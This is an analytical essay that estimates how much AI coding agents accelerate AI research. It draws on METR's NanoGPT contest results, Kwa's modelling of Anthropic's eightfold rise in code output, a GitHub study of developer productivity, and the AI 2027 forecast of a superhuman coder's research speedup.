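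METR then gave agents five days and up to $10,000 each to try to beat a record from March 2026. METR re-ran their solutions and found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had reported progress that turned out to be random variation between runs.

METR summarises such results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, while METR estimates that the whole contest took roughly $250,000 of human labour. These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120 if people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

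A company can't simply run the agent again and get another 1.5%. METR compares research to picking apples. An agent quickly collects the improvements within its reach, and extra money then brings little because the remaining ones need ideas it doesn't have. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer thought roughly 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to adopt, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. The exceptions included a redesign of the program that feeds text to the chips, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring how long each training step took.

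The agents' choices also wasted compute. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents used their chips inefficiently, partly because its set-up gave them constant access to 32. The two human contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, 25 in total. Later models may be much better at this. The March record also already included some improvements found by AI, which left fewer easy ones for the agents to find.

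### Does human effort follow the novel part of a task?

Liang's novelty bottleneck offers a general explanation for why people have to stay involved. In the simulation with 30% novel decisions, human effort breaks down as follows.

| Human effort per decision | Ordinary agent | More capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying what is wanted | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Checking | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Correcting mistakes | 0.49 | 0.04 |
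| Total | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The better agent nearly eliminates corrections but doesn't reduce the effort spent on specification, so specification's share of the person's effort rises from 36% to 83%. A researcher would therefore spend less time fixing an agent's work and a larger share of their time deciding what the work should be.

However, Liang built this result into the simulation by giving both agents the same fraction of novel decisions. A better agent may also be better at guessing what a researcher wants. In another of Liang's simulations, human effort fell from 1.05 units per decision when the agent could guess none of the person's intentions to 0.15 when it could guess 90% of them. Effort remained proportional to task size in both cases, but Liang calls that proportionality "essentially bookkeeping", because the model assumes each decision has a fixed chance of needing a person.

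OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check of that assumption. If an agent had the same independent risk of needing help in every hour of a task, doubling the task's length would square the agent's chance of finishing alone. October's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would then predict 21% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, but the actual rate was 35%. For March, the predicted rate was 5% and the actual rate was 13%. The longer tasks therefore needed less help per hour than the assumption implies.

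This suggests that a task's length is a poor guide to how much human effort it needs, which is compatible with Liang's broader claim that novelty matters more. It doesn't refute Liang's argument, because researchers may delegate a long task only when it looks routine, and the same pattern would appear if tasks of every length were a mix of very easy and very hard ones.

Other evidence supports the broader claim more directly. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. However, a request that needs expertise isn't necessarily novel, since a difficult calculation can be routine for a specialist.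 The number of follow-up messages also doesn't measure how long the scientists spent thinking.

METR estimated that in the NanoGPT contest, an original improvement took about eight times as much human effort, per 1% gained, as one copied from elsewhere. The estimates came largely from an AI model that read the code changes, and they matched the contributors' own recollections only weakly. They also leave out the effort of inventing the copied ideas. Even so, a factor of eight suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding ideas.

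Better agents can still save people time when the problem is fixed. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, or trains it further for a particular purpose. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot, and because METR chose the problem and the measure of success, the result doesn't cover the work of deciding that this program was worth speeding up.

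### Whether AI will stay weak at judgement

The limit on how much faster research could go if only coding were automated assumes that the rest of the research process, including judgement, stays the same, so it doesn't depend on whether AI remains bad at it. If AI learned excellent judgement the following year, research would go faster than this limit, but the limit would still be correct because the extra speed would come from automating judgement as well.

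There is reasonable evidence that judgement would limit the speed-up. One of the two NanoGPT contributors said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Both described spending most of their time on ideas that failed, and writing up a successful one could be very quick. But people also have to code and run the ideas that fail. A superhuman coder would have helped these contributors reject bad ideas sooner, even if it had no good ones of its own. Their experiments also needed unusually little compute, and at a frontier company they would have had to compete for chips.

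Data from OpenAI are harder to interpret. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, points out that researchers' use of coding agents had risen about tenfold since July and that each contributor was changing far more code. But the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of good ideas could explain this, but so could a shortage of chips or a move towards larger experiments. OpenAI had also restricted some of its research systems since July for security reasons.

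On the second question, AI's judgement already seems to be improving. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's staff credited people with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but said that the coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", though one researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. These are recollections, and the staff may find it hard to say where an idea came from, particularly after a long exchange with an agent.

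In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects, by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The best models scored 65% on average in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models, including those two, met the standard expected of an employee. The tasks also include graphic design, so the scores only loosely measure research judgement.

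Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on those with checkable answers, although METR's staff had no use for the evaluations the models designed. Slow feedback is the main reason to expect judgement to lag behind coding. It makes judgement hard to teach, but not impossible, since human researchers also learn it from a limited number of projects. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, rather than an automated intern, by March 2028.

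## Whether cheaper code can replace other research work

If research needs as much human judgement as before, faster coding can at most double the output of a researcher who spent half their time coding. The limit is higher if researchers can substitute extra code for some of their planning, debate and analysis. They often can, though code cannot replace some kinds of research work.

### Work that extra code can replace

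Suppose a team has ten ideas for improving a training method, one of which works. The team can debate for two days and then spend a day coding a test of its favourite, with a 40% chance of having picked the right one. If it picks wrongly, it starts again with ten new ideas, so on average it finds an improvement every 7.5 days. Testing all ten ideas would take ten days of coding, so debating first is faster.

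If coding becomes ten times faster, the team finds an improvement every 5.25 days if it still debates first, while testing all ten ideas takes only one day. By writing extra code instead of judging which idea to test, the team finds improvements 7.5 times as fast as before. Amdahl's law would have capped the speedup at 1.5, because coding took up only a third of the team's time.

Researchers can also write programs that reduce the analysis they have to do. If a tool for comparing training runs takes 20 hours to write and saves an hour a week, it takes 20 weeks to make up the time spent writing it, and the project may be over by then. If coding is ten times faster, the tool takes two hours to write and makes up that time in two weeks.

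Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* describes employees using Claude to build exploratory tools and do long-postponed repairs. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic would hardly have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so the fixes were probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's work. But engineers no longer have to investigate the errors that the fixes prevent.

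Anthropic also makes a more general argument that coding can replace other research work. It says that ideas as important as the transformer come along only every few years, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, many easily coded attempts could replace a good deal of foresight.

### Work that it cannot replace

The team that tests every idea needs chips as well as code. Before AI, it started one run every three days. Now it starts ten a day, thirty times as many, and if it can't get the chips, it has to go back to debating. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers in general can't find out which of their ideas work without compute, however many they have coded.

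Extra code also can't answer a question that the available experiments don't address, such as whether a method that fails in small models would work in a large one.

In other cases, extra code creates more work for people. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. Staff also came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue, so somebody has to choose among them.

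AI can also take over some code review. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. But this automates review as well as coding, so the time it saves is not a gain from automating coding alone.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, summarises all these cases in one number. It would be high for a researcher with many small, cheap experiments to run and close to zero for someone deciding whether to change a three-month training run.

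### What an eightfold rise in code implies

Anthropic's code output provides a way to estimate the effect of this substitution. According to the company, the amount of code each engineer merged into its shared codebase per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, but was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026. Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged as of May.

In July 2026, Kwa asked how much researcher uplift this implies. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI speeds up only their coding, and that a new line of code is as good as an old one. He also assumed that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

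When σ is 1, researchers keep spending half their time coding, so they produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work. The uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

For other values of σ, the coding speedup is no longer 8, because researchers change how much time they spend coding. If S is the coding speedup, U the uplift and M the increase in code output, the best division of time gives

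M = S^σ × U^(1−σ)

Combined with the constant-elasticity formula for uplift, this determines both S and U once M and σ are known. When σ is 0.5 and M is 8, the two equations reduce to

S − 4√S − 4 = 0

The solution is √S = 4.83, so coding is 23.3 times faster. The uplift is 64/23.3, or 2.75. To write eight times as much code at 23.3 times the speed, researchers need about a third of their old coding time, or 17% of their working week. That leaves 83% for other work instead of 50%, so they do 1.66 times as much of it. With σ at 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the two increases, 8 and 1.66, which is also 2.75.

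The table gives Kwa's results for several values of σ, along with the amount of other work that each one implies.

| σ | Coding speedup | Time now spent coding | Other work done | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 1.93 times | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 1.66 times | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | unchanged | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 0.34 times | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 0.1 times | 3.07 |

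The coding speedup varies enormously between rows, but the uplift barely changes. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains this with two effects that nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, extra code adds less value, but researchers would also have moved a lot of time from coding to other work. Coding must then have become extremely fast for them to still produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, extra code adds more value, but part of the increase comes from researchers spending more time coding and less on other work.

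How closely the effects cancel depends on the size of the increase. For σ near 1, Kwa shows that

change in ln U ≈ p(1 − p) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

where p is the old coding share. The term in square brackets is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. When M is 8 it is only 0.08, so raising σ from 1 to 1.5 changes the uplift by about 1%. For a much smaller increase in code, σ would matter more.

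The uplift depends heavily on the coding share, even when M is 8. With σ at 1, the uplift is exactly 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, 2.3 if they spent 40%, and 3.5 if they spent 60%. Since nobody has measured the share, the uplift of 2.83 is much less certain than the small differences in the table suggest.

### Why Amdahl's law would allow only a doubling

If Amdahl's law held strictly (σ = 0), researchers who could code instantly would have twice as much time for other work. They could finish twice as many projects, which would need twice as much code. An eightfold increase would be possible only if they had spent 87.5% of their time coding.

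Kwa therefore rules out σ = 0. He also thinks it reasonable that coding at Anthropic is less than 23 times faster and that contributors still spend more than 17% of their time on it. If both are true, σ would be above 0.5 and researcher uplift would already be above the Amdahl cap of 2.

This argument holds only if researchers had a good reason to write so much code. Kwa takes their choices as evidence that the extra code is valuable. Someone confident that code can't replace other research work could take the same figures as evidence that researchers are writing too much code. The eightfold figure doesn't show who is right, because it measures the amount of code and not its value.

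### How much of the new code counts

Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In October 2025, Redwood Research had guessed that AI could write 90% of a company's code while making its engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very little value.

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they could not. The central estimate is 1.83, which Kwa himself calls sketchy. Dividing the 8-fold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which lowers the uplift to 2.1 when σ is 1.

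Kwa replies that wordiness explains at most about a factor of two, as the timing of the increase suggests. In the last quarter of 2025, code output per person was 2.5 times its old level, and AI already wrote most of it. Over the next two quarters, output rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level. The newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones, so most of the later growth must have another cause. But Kwa concedes that code could become more bloated once researchers no longer have time to read it.

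This is a good reply to the objection about wordiness, but it doesn't show that the later code was useful. People who had learned to delegate to better agents might have used them for tasks of steadily lower value, which would produce the same rise.

Kwa takes seriously the possibility that the extra code may be barely useful, and his examples from METR include a web page for following agents during long runs. He points out that his model already allows for some loss of value. With σ at 1, when code output rises eightfold, the last line adds only about 35% as much as a line did before AI. A further discount is justified only if the extra code is worth even less than that.

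He also derives a minimum value for such code. Suppose AI makes a trivial tool 25 times faster to build. A sensible researcher builds it only if an hour spent on it is worth at least as much as an hour of writing core code by hand. That hour now produces what once took 25 hours, so each of those old hours must be worth at least 1/25, or 4%, of an hour of core coding. But this minimum does little to support the estimate of 2.83, because most of the extra code could meet it and still be nearly worthless.

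**Code that isn't for research.** Anthropic sells software, including its coding agent Claude Code, and writing more of it may bring in revenue without improving the next model. Suppose research and products each accounted for half of the old code. If research code has since grown fourfold and product code twelvefold, the total has grown eightfold, but the uplift for researchers is only 2. Kwa agrees that research would have sped up less if the gains were concentrated in other jobs. He worries less about newcomers being added to the average, because those who wrote little code would lower it.

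Working with an agent can be more fun than planning or reading, so researchers may do more of it than is good for their research. Anthropic says it doesn't reward employees for the number of lines they write, which removes one incentive to code too much, but researchers may still do so because they enjoy it. Kwa calls his assumption that people divide their time rationally "somewhat dubious", and thinks the problem probably gets worse as AI gets faster. He lists it as a plausible reason the true uplift could be below 2.

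**Gains on low-stakes code.** AI probably speeds up coding a quick chart more than changing the program that trains the company's largest model. Kwa models this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts that substitute poorly for each other, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. He sets the speedup on high-stakes code at the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so a 27-fold speedup on low-stakes code would go with a threefold speedup on high-stakes code.

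If low-stakes and high-stakes coding used to take equal time, total output grows eightfold when low-stakes coding becomes 22.6 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster. Researchers then produce nearly twelve times as much low-stakes code but only about four times as much high-stakes code. The value of all the code rises about sixfold, and the uplift is 2.49. Kwa considers it plausible that low-stakes code takes 30% to 90% of coding time, which gives uplifts of 2.66 to 2.33. If he also allows for wordiness, the range becomes 1.84 to 2.08.

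Kwa thinks a more extreme version is unlikely, where AI makes people more than 20 times faster on a small amount of trivial code and no faster on anything important. He argues that hardly anyone still writes code by hand, so AI must be helping with important code too.

### If only a third of the extra code is real

Kwa concludes that uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2 and that 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate. His METR colleague Nate Rush also finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one number. Rush writes that in the early days of AI automating its own development, "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". He also gives more weight than Kwa does to doubts about which people the figure covers.

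Rush's main objection is that the effects of modest problems multiply. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very low value, an eightfold increase in code becomes an effective increase of 8/(1.5 × 2), or about 2.7 times. With σ at 1, the uplift is then 1.63.

A slightly milder assumption is that only a third of the *extra* code is useful. Researchers used to produce 1 unit of code and now produce 8, so a third of the 7 extra units raises their useful output from 1 to 3.33. With σ at 1, the uplift is 1.83. If the other two thirds of the extra code were worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code, rather than nothing, the uplift would be between 1.89 and 2.07.

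| How much of the new code counts | Useful increase in code | Uplift if σ = 0.5 | Uplift if σ = 1 | Uplift if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 8 | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| All, after correcting for wordiness | 4.4 | 2.22 | 2.09 | 1.97 |
| A third of the extra code | 3.3 | 1.98 | 1.83 | 1.69 |
| A third of all the code | 2.7 | 1.78 | 1.63 | 1.50 |

For the smaller increases, σ matters again, and a *lower* σ gives a higher uplift. If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers would write that much more code only if coding had become very fast, which would free a lot of their time for other work.

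The evidence against strict Amdahl conditions also becomes weaker. A 2.7-fold increase is still more than the doubling that Amdahl's law allows when the coding share is 50%. But the law would allow it if the coding share were 62.5%, or if the share were 50% and AI had also made the rest of researchers' work 1.33 times faster. Kwa expects some speedup on other work, and calculates that a 1.3-fold speedup there would raise his estimate of uplift from 2.83 to 3.22, though the higher figure would no longer describe coding alone.

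In April 2026 Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that researcher uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55, and 1.75 for research engineering alone. If σ is 1 and researchers spend half their time coding, an uplift of 1.55 corresponds to a 2.4-fold increase in useful code, close to the bottom row of the table. The difference between Kwa's estimate and this one may therefore come mainly from different assumptions about the value of the new code.

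Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by checking the code itself. To measure wordiness, it could have an AI system shorten samples of old and new code as far as possible without changing what they do, then compare how much of each remains. Finding out whether the new programs were worth writing is harder and would require tracking whether anybody used their results. METR (2026) faced a similar problem when it designed a survey of AI users, and asked separately about the speed and the value of their work.

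### Code and human effort in ordinary software

The best evidence that code is a poor substitute for human effort comes from outside AI research. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, and measured the change in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

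The researchers followed the work through six stages, from lines of code to releases, the finished versions that developers publish. The table shows the gains from autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and from interactive agents such as Claude Code, which edit and run code under supervision.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Claude Code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +981% |
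| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +288% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +199% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% | +146% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +49% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +29% |

Developers who adopted Claude Code changed nearly eleven times as many lines but published only 29% more releases. If they had spent half their time coding, Kwa's formula with σ at 1 would convert their elevenfold increase into an uplift of 3.3. The comparison with Anthropic's figures is rough, because Anthropic counts only merged code, which may exclude many false starts that GitHub's totals include. Still, a large increase in lines can be weak evidence of how much more work gets finished.

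Wordy code could inflate the number of lines and perhaps files, but it wouldn't directly increase commits, pull requests or releases. Demirer and colleagues found the same decline for autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects every suggestion. Lines per commit didn't fall after adoption, so developers weren't just dividing the same work into smaller pieces.

To estimate σ, they assumed that people at each stage combine what comes from the stage before with their own effort. If output from the previous stage grows by a factor A while people's effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

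[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when the previous stage supplies 1% more. The values that best fit the autocomplete results were about 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ, so ρ is −3. For a 228% increase in lines, the formula predicts gains of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the five later stages. The measured gains were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%.

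With those values, even infinitely many lines of code would increase releases by only about 9.5%, hardly more than the 9.1% predicted for autocomplete. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, which is possible because they also help with later stages. When Demirer and colleagues applied the autocomplete values to these agents, they underpredicted the gains in files, commits and pull requests by about two thirds.

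A blog commentary applies Amdahl's law to the results of Demirer and colleagues' study, treating the increase in commits as the coding speedup and the increase in releases as the overall speedup. By this estimate, 35% of the work benefits from autocomplete and 32% from interactive agents. A share of 35% would cap the overall speedup at 1.54 times. But these estimates depend on which stage represents coding. If the 741% increase in lines of code were used as the coding speedup instead, the share would be 19% and the cap 1.24 times.

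More software also didn't lead to more use. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026, while the use of new apps in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps that received fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the new apps may be poor, or that people may not have found the good ones. If the apps are poor, they would be a commercial version of the barely useful code that worries Kwa.

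### Whether the software estimate applies to AI research

A σ of 0.25 does not fit Kwa's assumptions well. If it held between coding and other research work at Anthropic, coding would have to be about 270 times faster to produce an eightfold rise in useful code, and researchers would spend only 1.5% of their time on it. If only a third of the extra code were useful, coding would have to be about 13 times faster, and researchers would spend 13% of their time on it. Those last two figures are plausible, so poor substitution is compatible with Anthropic's figures if most of the extra code has little value. In the one-third case, the uplift would be about 2.1, and infinitely fast coding would raise it to at most 2.5.

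The two elasticities also describe different kinds of substitution. Demirer and colleagues estimate how well a larger supply of code makes up for human effort in checking and assembling it. Kwa's σ covers everything researchers do besides coding, including choosing ideas, and researchers can test ten ideas instead of debating them. A script for a single experiment may also never need to be released or maintained. Both factors could make σ higher in AI research than in ordinary software, at least while chips are available for the extra tests.

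The software estimate also has weaknesses. Demirer and colleagues describe their model as highly stylised and its parameters as suggestive. They fitted the parameters only to autocomplete, and assumed that developers don't move time between stages when coding gets faster. Their data mostly cover public projects and leave out companies' internal software, where most AI research takes place. Releases are an imperfect measure of output, because developers may put more improvements into each one.

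Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code written and software shipped to narrow as AI takes over more of the later stages. Interactive agents have already increased releases by twice as much as autocomplete did. If the same happens in AI research, people will get more out of each line of code because AI will have begun to check and assemble code as well as write it.

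## Forecasts of research speedup from a superhuman coder

The best-known forecast of how much automated coding would speed up AI research comes from AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. In its takeoff supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make AI research five times as fast. They expected much larger speedups from later systems that also choose and interpret experiments.

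| System | What it does better than people | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Coding | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human researcher, 30 times faster and with 30 times as many workers | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | The same job, but far better than any human | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than any human | 2,000 |

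The first figure affects how soon the later systems arrive. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that people without AI would need about four more years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, unless the first superhuman coder can already do the rest of a researcher's job. A constant speedup of 5 would cut that to ten months, and a speedup of 2 would cut it to two years. Their simulation gives about four months, because research keeps getting faster along the way.

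### How AI 2027 arrived at a speedup of 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about 100 times faster and accept that analysis, planning and waiting for runs then become bottlenecks. They guess how much a company would gain by reorganising its research around nearly instantaneous coding. They don't estimate what share of the work is coding.

| Change | Guessed effect on research speed |
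|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most important project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments and choosing research that needs less compute | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and unwatched runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots shared by identical copies | 0.8 to 1 times |
| All together | 5.8 times (3.4 to 10) |

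The combined range assumes that the errors in the five guesses are independent. If all five guesses were too high for the same reason, the result could be as low as 1.9, the product of the lowest value for each guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5 and stress that it is "just a guess".

The largest factor, 1.5 to 3, depends on research judgement as well as coding speed. Today, a team with a fifth of the company's chips might go only 1.5 times as fast if it had all of them, because the chips would sit idle while it wrote code. If coding were instantaneous, the team could go five times as fast with all the chips, but the other teams would have to stop their experiments. If five projects were equally valuable, the company would gain nothing by running one of them five times as fast and pausing the rest. To gain a factor of 1.5 to 3, it would have to pick a project worth 1.5 to 3 times the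 average. Without this factor, the central estimate falls from 5.8 to about 2.8.

The same method gave a speedup of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland considered too high. They used 25 instead, because two survey-based methods gave 26 and 24. They acknowledge that this casts doubt on their figure of 5 for the coder. If the method exaggerates both speedups by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, the coder's should be about 2.4, though it may not exaggerate them equally.

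The AI 2027 team also had a small survey from late 2024, in which four researchers at frontier companies estimated that AI was making their whole company's research about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. Another researcher later said 2. Lifland suspected that the answers were too high, partly because at least two people seemed to confuse faster work with faster research. Under Greenblatt's formula, a research speedup of 1.15 requires an uplift of 1.29. If coding takes half of researchers' time, they would have to code 1.8 times as fast to get that uplift. That seems high for a period when METR's trial found that AI was slowing experienced open-source developers down.

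### The coding share that a speedup of 5 requires

Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for the superhuman AI researcher also implies a rule for converting researcher uplift into research speedup. Drawing on informal polls, they assume that researchers with a tenth of the compute would make progress at 40% of the usual rate. If everyone worked 30 times as fast, they would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work as they experienced it. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would reduce progress per working hour to 22%, so research would go about 7 times as fast. (Their formula actually gives 26%, or nearly 8 times.)

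This is equivalent to raising the uplift to the power of 0.6, close to Greenblatt's 0.55. The supplement therefore implies that making *all* research work 30 times faster would speed up research by a factor of 7 or 8, while making *only coding* 100 times faster would speed it up by a factor of 5. Both can be true only if coding is nearly all of the work, or if extra code is very effective at replacing other work or saving compute.

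The following table shows what a speedup of 5 requires if coding becomes 100 times faster and the supply of useful experiment compute doesn't change. The coding share is the fraction of frontier researchers' working time that went to coding before AI.

| Labour exponent | Researcher uplift needed | Coding share needed under Amdahl's law | σ needed if the coding share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (compute imposes no limit) | 5 | 81% | 0.72 |
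| 0.7 | 10 | 91% | 1 |
| 0.6 (implied by AI 2027) | 14.6 | 94% | 1.15 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 18.7 | 96% | 1.25 |

All of these coding shares are above even the 70% in the earlier example that used a broad definition of coding. The values of σ are easier to defend. Kwa considers values up to 3, although the study of GitHub developers found only 0.25.

Saving compute could make up some of the difference. With a coding share of 50% and strict Amdahl conditions, a hundredfold coding speedup makes research 1.46 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. For a fivefold research speedup, the coder would also have to make each chip about 15 times as useful for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how much further the company's compute would go with smaller experiments and with less waste, and the midpoints of their two guesses multiply to 2.4. With that gain, research would go 2.2 times as fast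 under Amdahl's law, or 5.3 times if σ is 1. Automating coding alone could therefore make research five times as fast, but only if researchers can replace much of their other work with code.

### Is AI 2027 a bet against Amdahl's law?

Soon after AI 2027 appeared, a critic called it a bet against Amdahl's law. The critic imagined 200 activities that go into AI R&D, each at least 0.1% of the work. In this example, AI became vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but barely helped with the other 10. Those 10 made up at least 1% of the work, so research could go at most 100 times as fast.

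The critic used this argument mainly against the later milestones, with their speedups of 250 and 2,000. It is stronger against the superhuman coder, because much more than 1% of the work is not coding. If half the work is not coding, the same reasoning gives a maximum speedup of 2.

One reply is that AI 2027 defines the later systems to include any activity that would otherwise hold research back. A superhuman AI researcher has to do the best researchers' whole job 30 times faster. Even if it were no better than people at the hard-to-automate 1% of the work, it would finish that 1% in a thirtieth of the time, which raises the cap on the speedup from 100 times to 3,000. The critic broadly accepted this but objected that AI 2027 expected such a capable system too soon. If the definition covers everything that goes into building better models, including gathering data, the forecast of 1.5 to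 10 years of unaided human work looked too short to the critic.

For a superhuman coder, this reply holds only for coding. The system can't be stuck on the hardest coding tasks, because by definition it matches the best coders. That is a reason to expect a very high coding speedup, but it doesn't speed up choosing or analysing experiments.

Another reply is that AI may be best at exactly the activities that take people longest. If 199 activities each took people one year, the last took 100 years, and all of them could go on at the same time, people would need 100 years to finish. An AI that took twice as long as people over some of the short activities but was 100 times faster at the long one would finish in 2 years. The critic answered that no single activity holds up AI research to that extent. Whether the reply supports a larger speedup from a superhuman coder depends on how often coding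 holds up research, which nobody has measured at a frontier company.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection and gave a different answer. They describe an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but doesn't speed up coding. Even if coding took half of researchers' time, much better experiments could more than double the rate of progress. This is a good argument against using researchers' hours alone to cap the estimated value of better judgement. But a superhuman coder has the opposite strengths, and may choose experiments no better than people do.

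The most useful reply for coding, which came up only briefly in the exchange, is that an AI can sometimes make up for poor judgement by producing many attempts and keeping the best. For example, a team might test ten ideas instead of debating them. The critic noted that this requires a good way to recognise the best attempt. In AI research, it usually also requires chips to run the attempts.

### How the December 2025 model changed the forecast

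*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a new model that the same group published in December 2025. Its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff but doesn't have to be as fast as a superhuman coder. A reader's comment summarizes the equations and shows how the model treats coding, compute and research judgement.

**Coding labour.** The model divides coding into many tasks that substitute poorly for each other, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one third. If AI did half of these tasks instantaneously and people moved to the rest, coding output would rise at most 2.8 times, because the remaining tasks would limit it. The model also assumes that coders working in parallel get in each other's way, so a hundred times as much coding labour makes coding only about ten times faster.

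The model includes experiment compute, whereas AI 2027's earlier model of when a superhuman coder would arrive counted only labour. Coding and compute together determine how many experiments a company can complete, with σ at about 0.87, and the model multiplies that number by the quality of the company's research judgement. It has no separate term for the hours people spend on analysis and planning, so it limits the benefit of faster coding when chips are scarce but not when human time is. If human time is also a limit, the model overstates how much automating coding alone would speed up research.

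One of the model's inputs is how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour. The summary gives a 90% range of 2 to 201 times the present rate, so the forecasters are very uncertain about this limit. Even if it is very high, a superhuman coder might not get close to it. The table below uses the model's formula and central value of σ, with experiment compute fixed. The middle row uses a limit of 20, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale.

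| Research speedup with unlimited coding | With coding 10 times faster | With coding 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 201 | 3.3 | 8.8 |

AI 2027's figure of 5 would require a limit somewhat above 20. With a limit of 2, the superhuman coder would be slightly less useful than Greenblatt's formula implies under Amdahl's law.

**Diminishing returns.** AI 2027 had assumed by mistake that a permanent doubling of research effort would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency, meaning how much capability a company gets from its compute. In the new model, each improvement makes the next harder to find:

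growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)^β

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI suddenly doubles research effort, growth doubles at first, then slows because the faster gains in efficiency make the remaining improvements harder sooner. Suppose research effort was already growing by 50% a year and progress was steady. A year after the doubling, growth would have fallen to 1.5 times the old rate, whatever the value of β. The company would still be working twice as fast as it could without AI on the same, now harder, problems. A one-off gain from coding would put the company permanently ahead of its old path, but its lead would grow more slowly over time.

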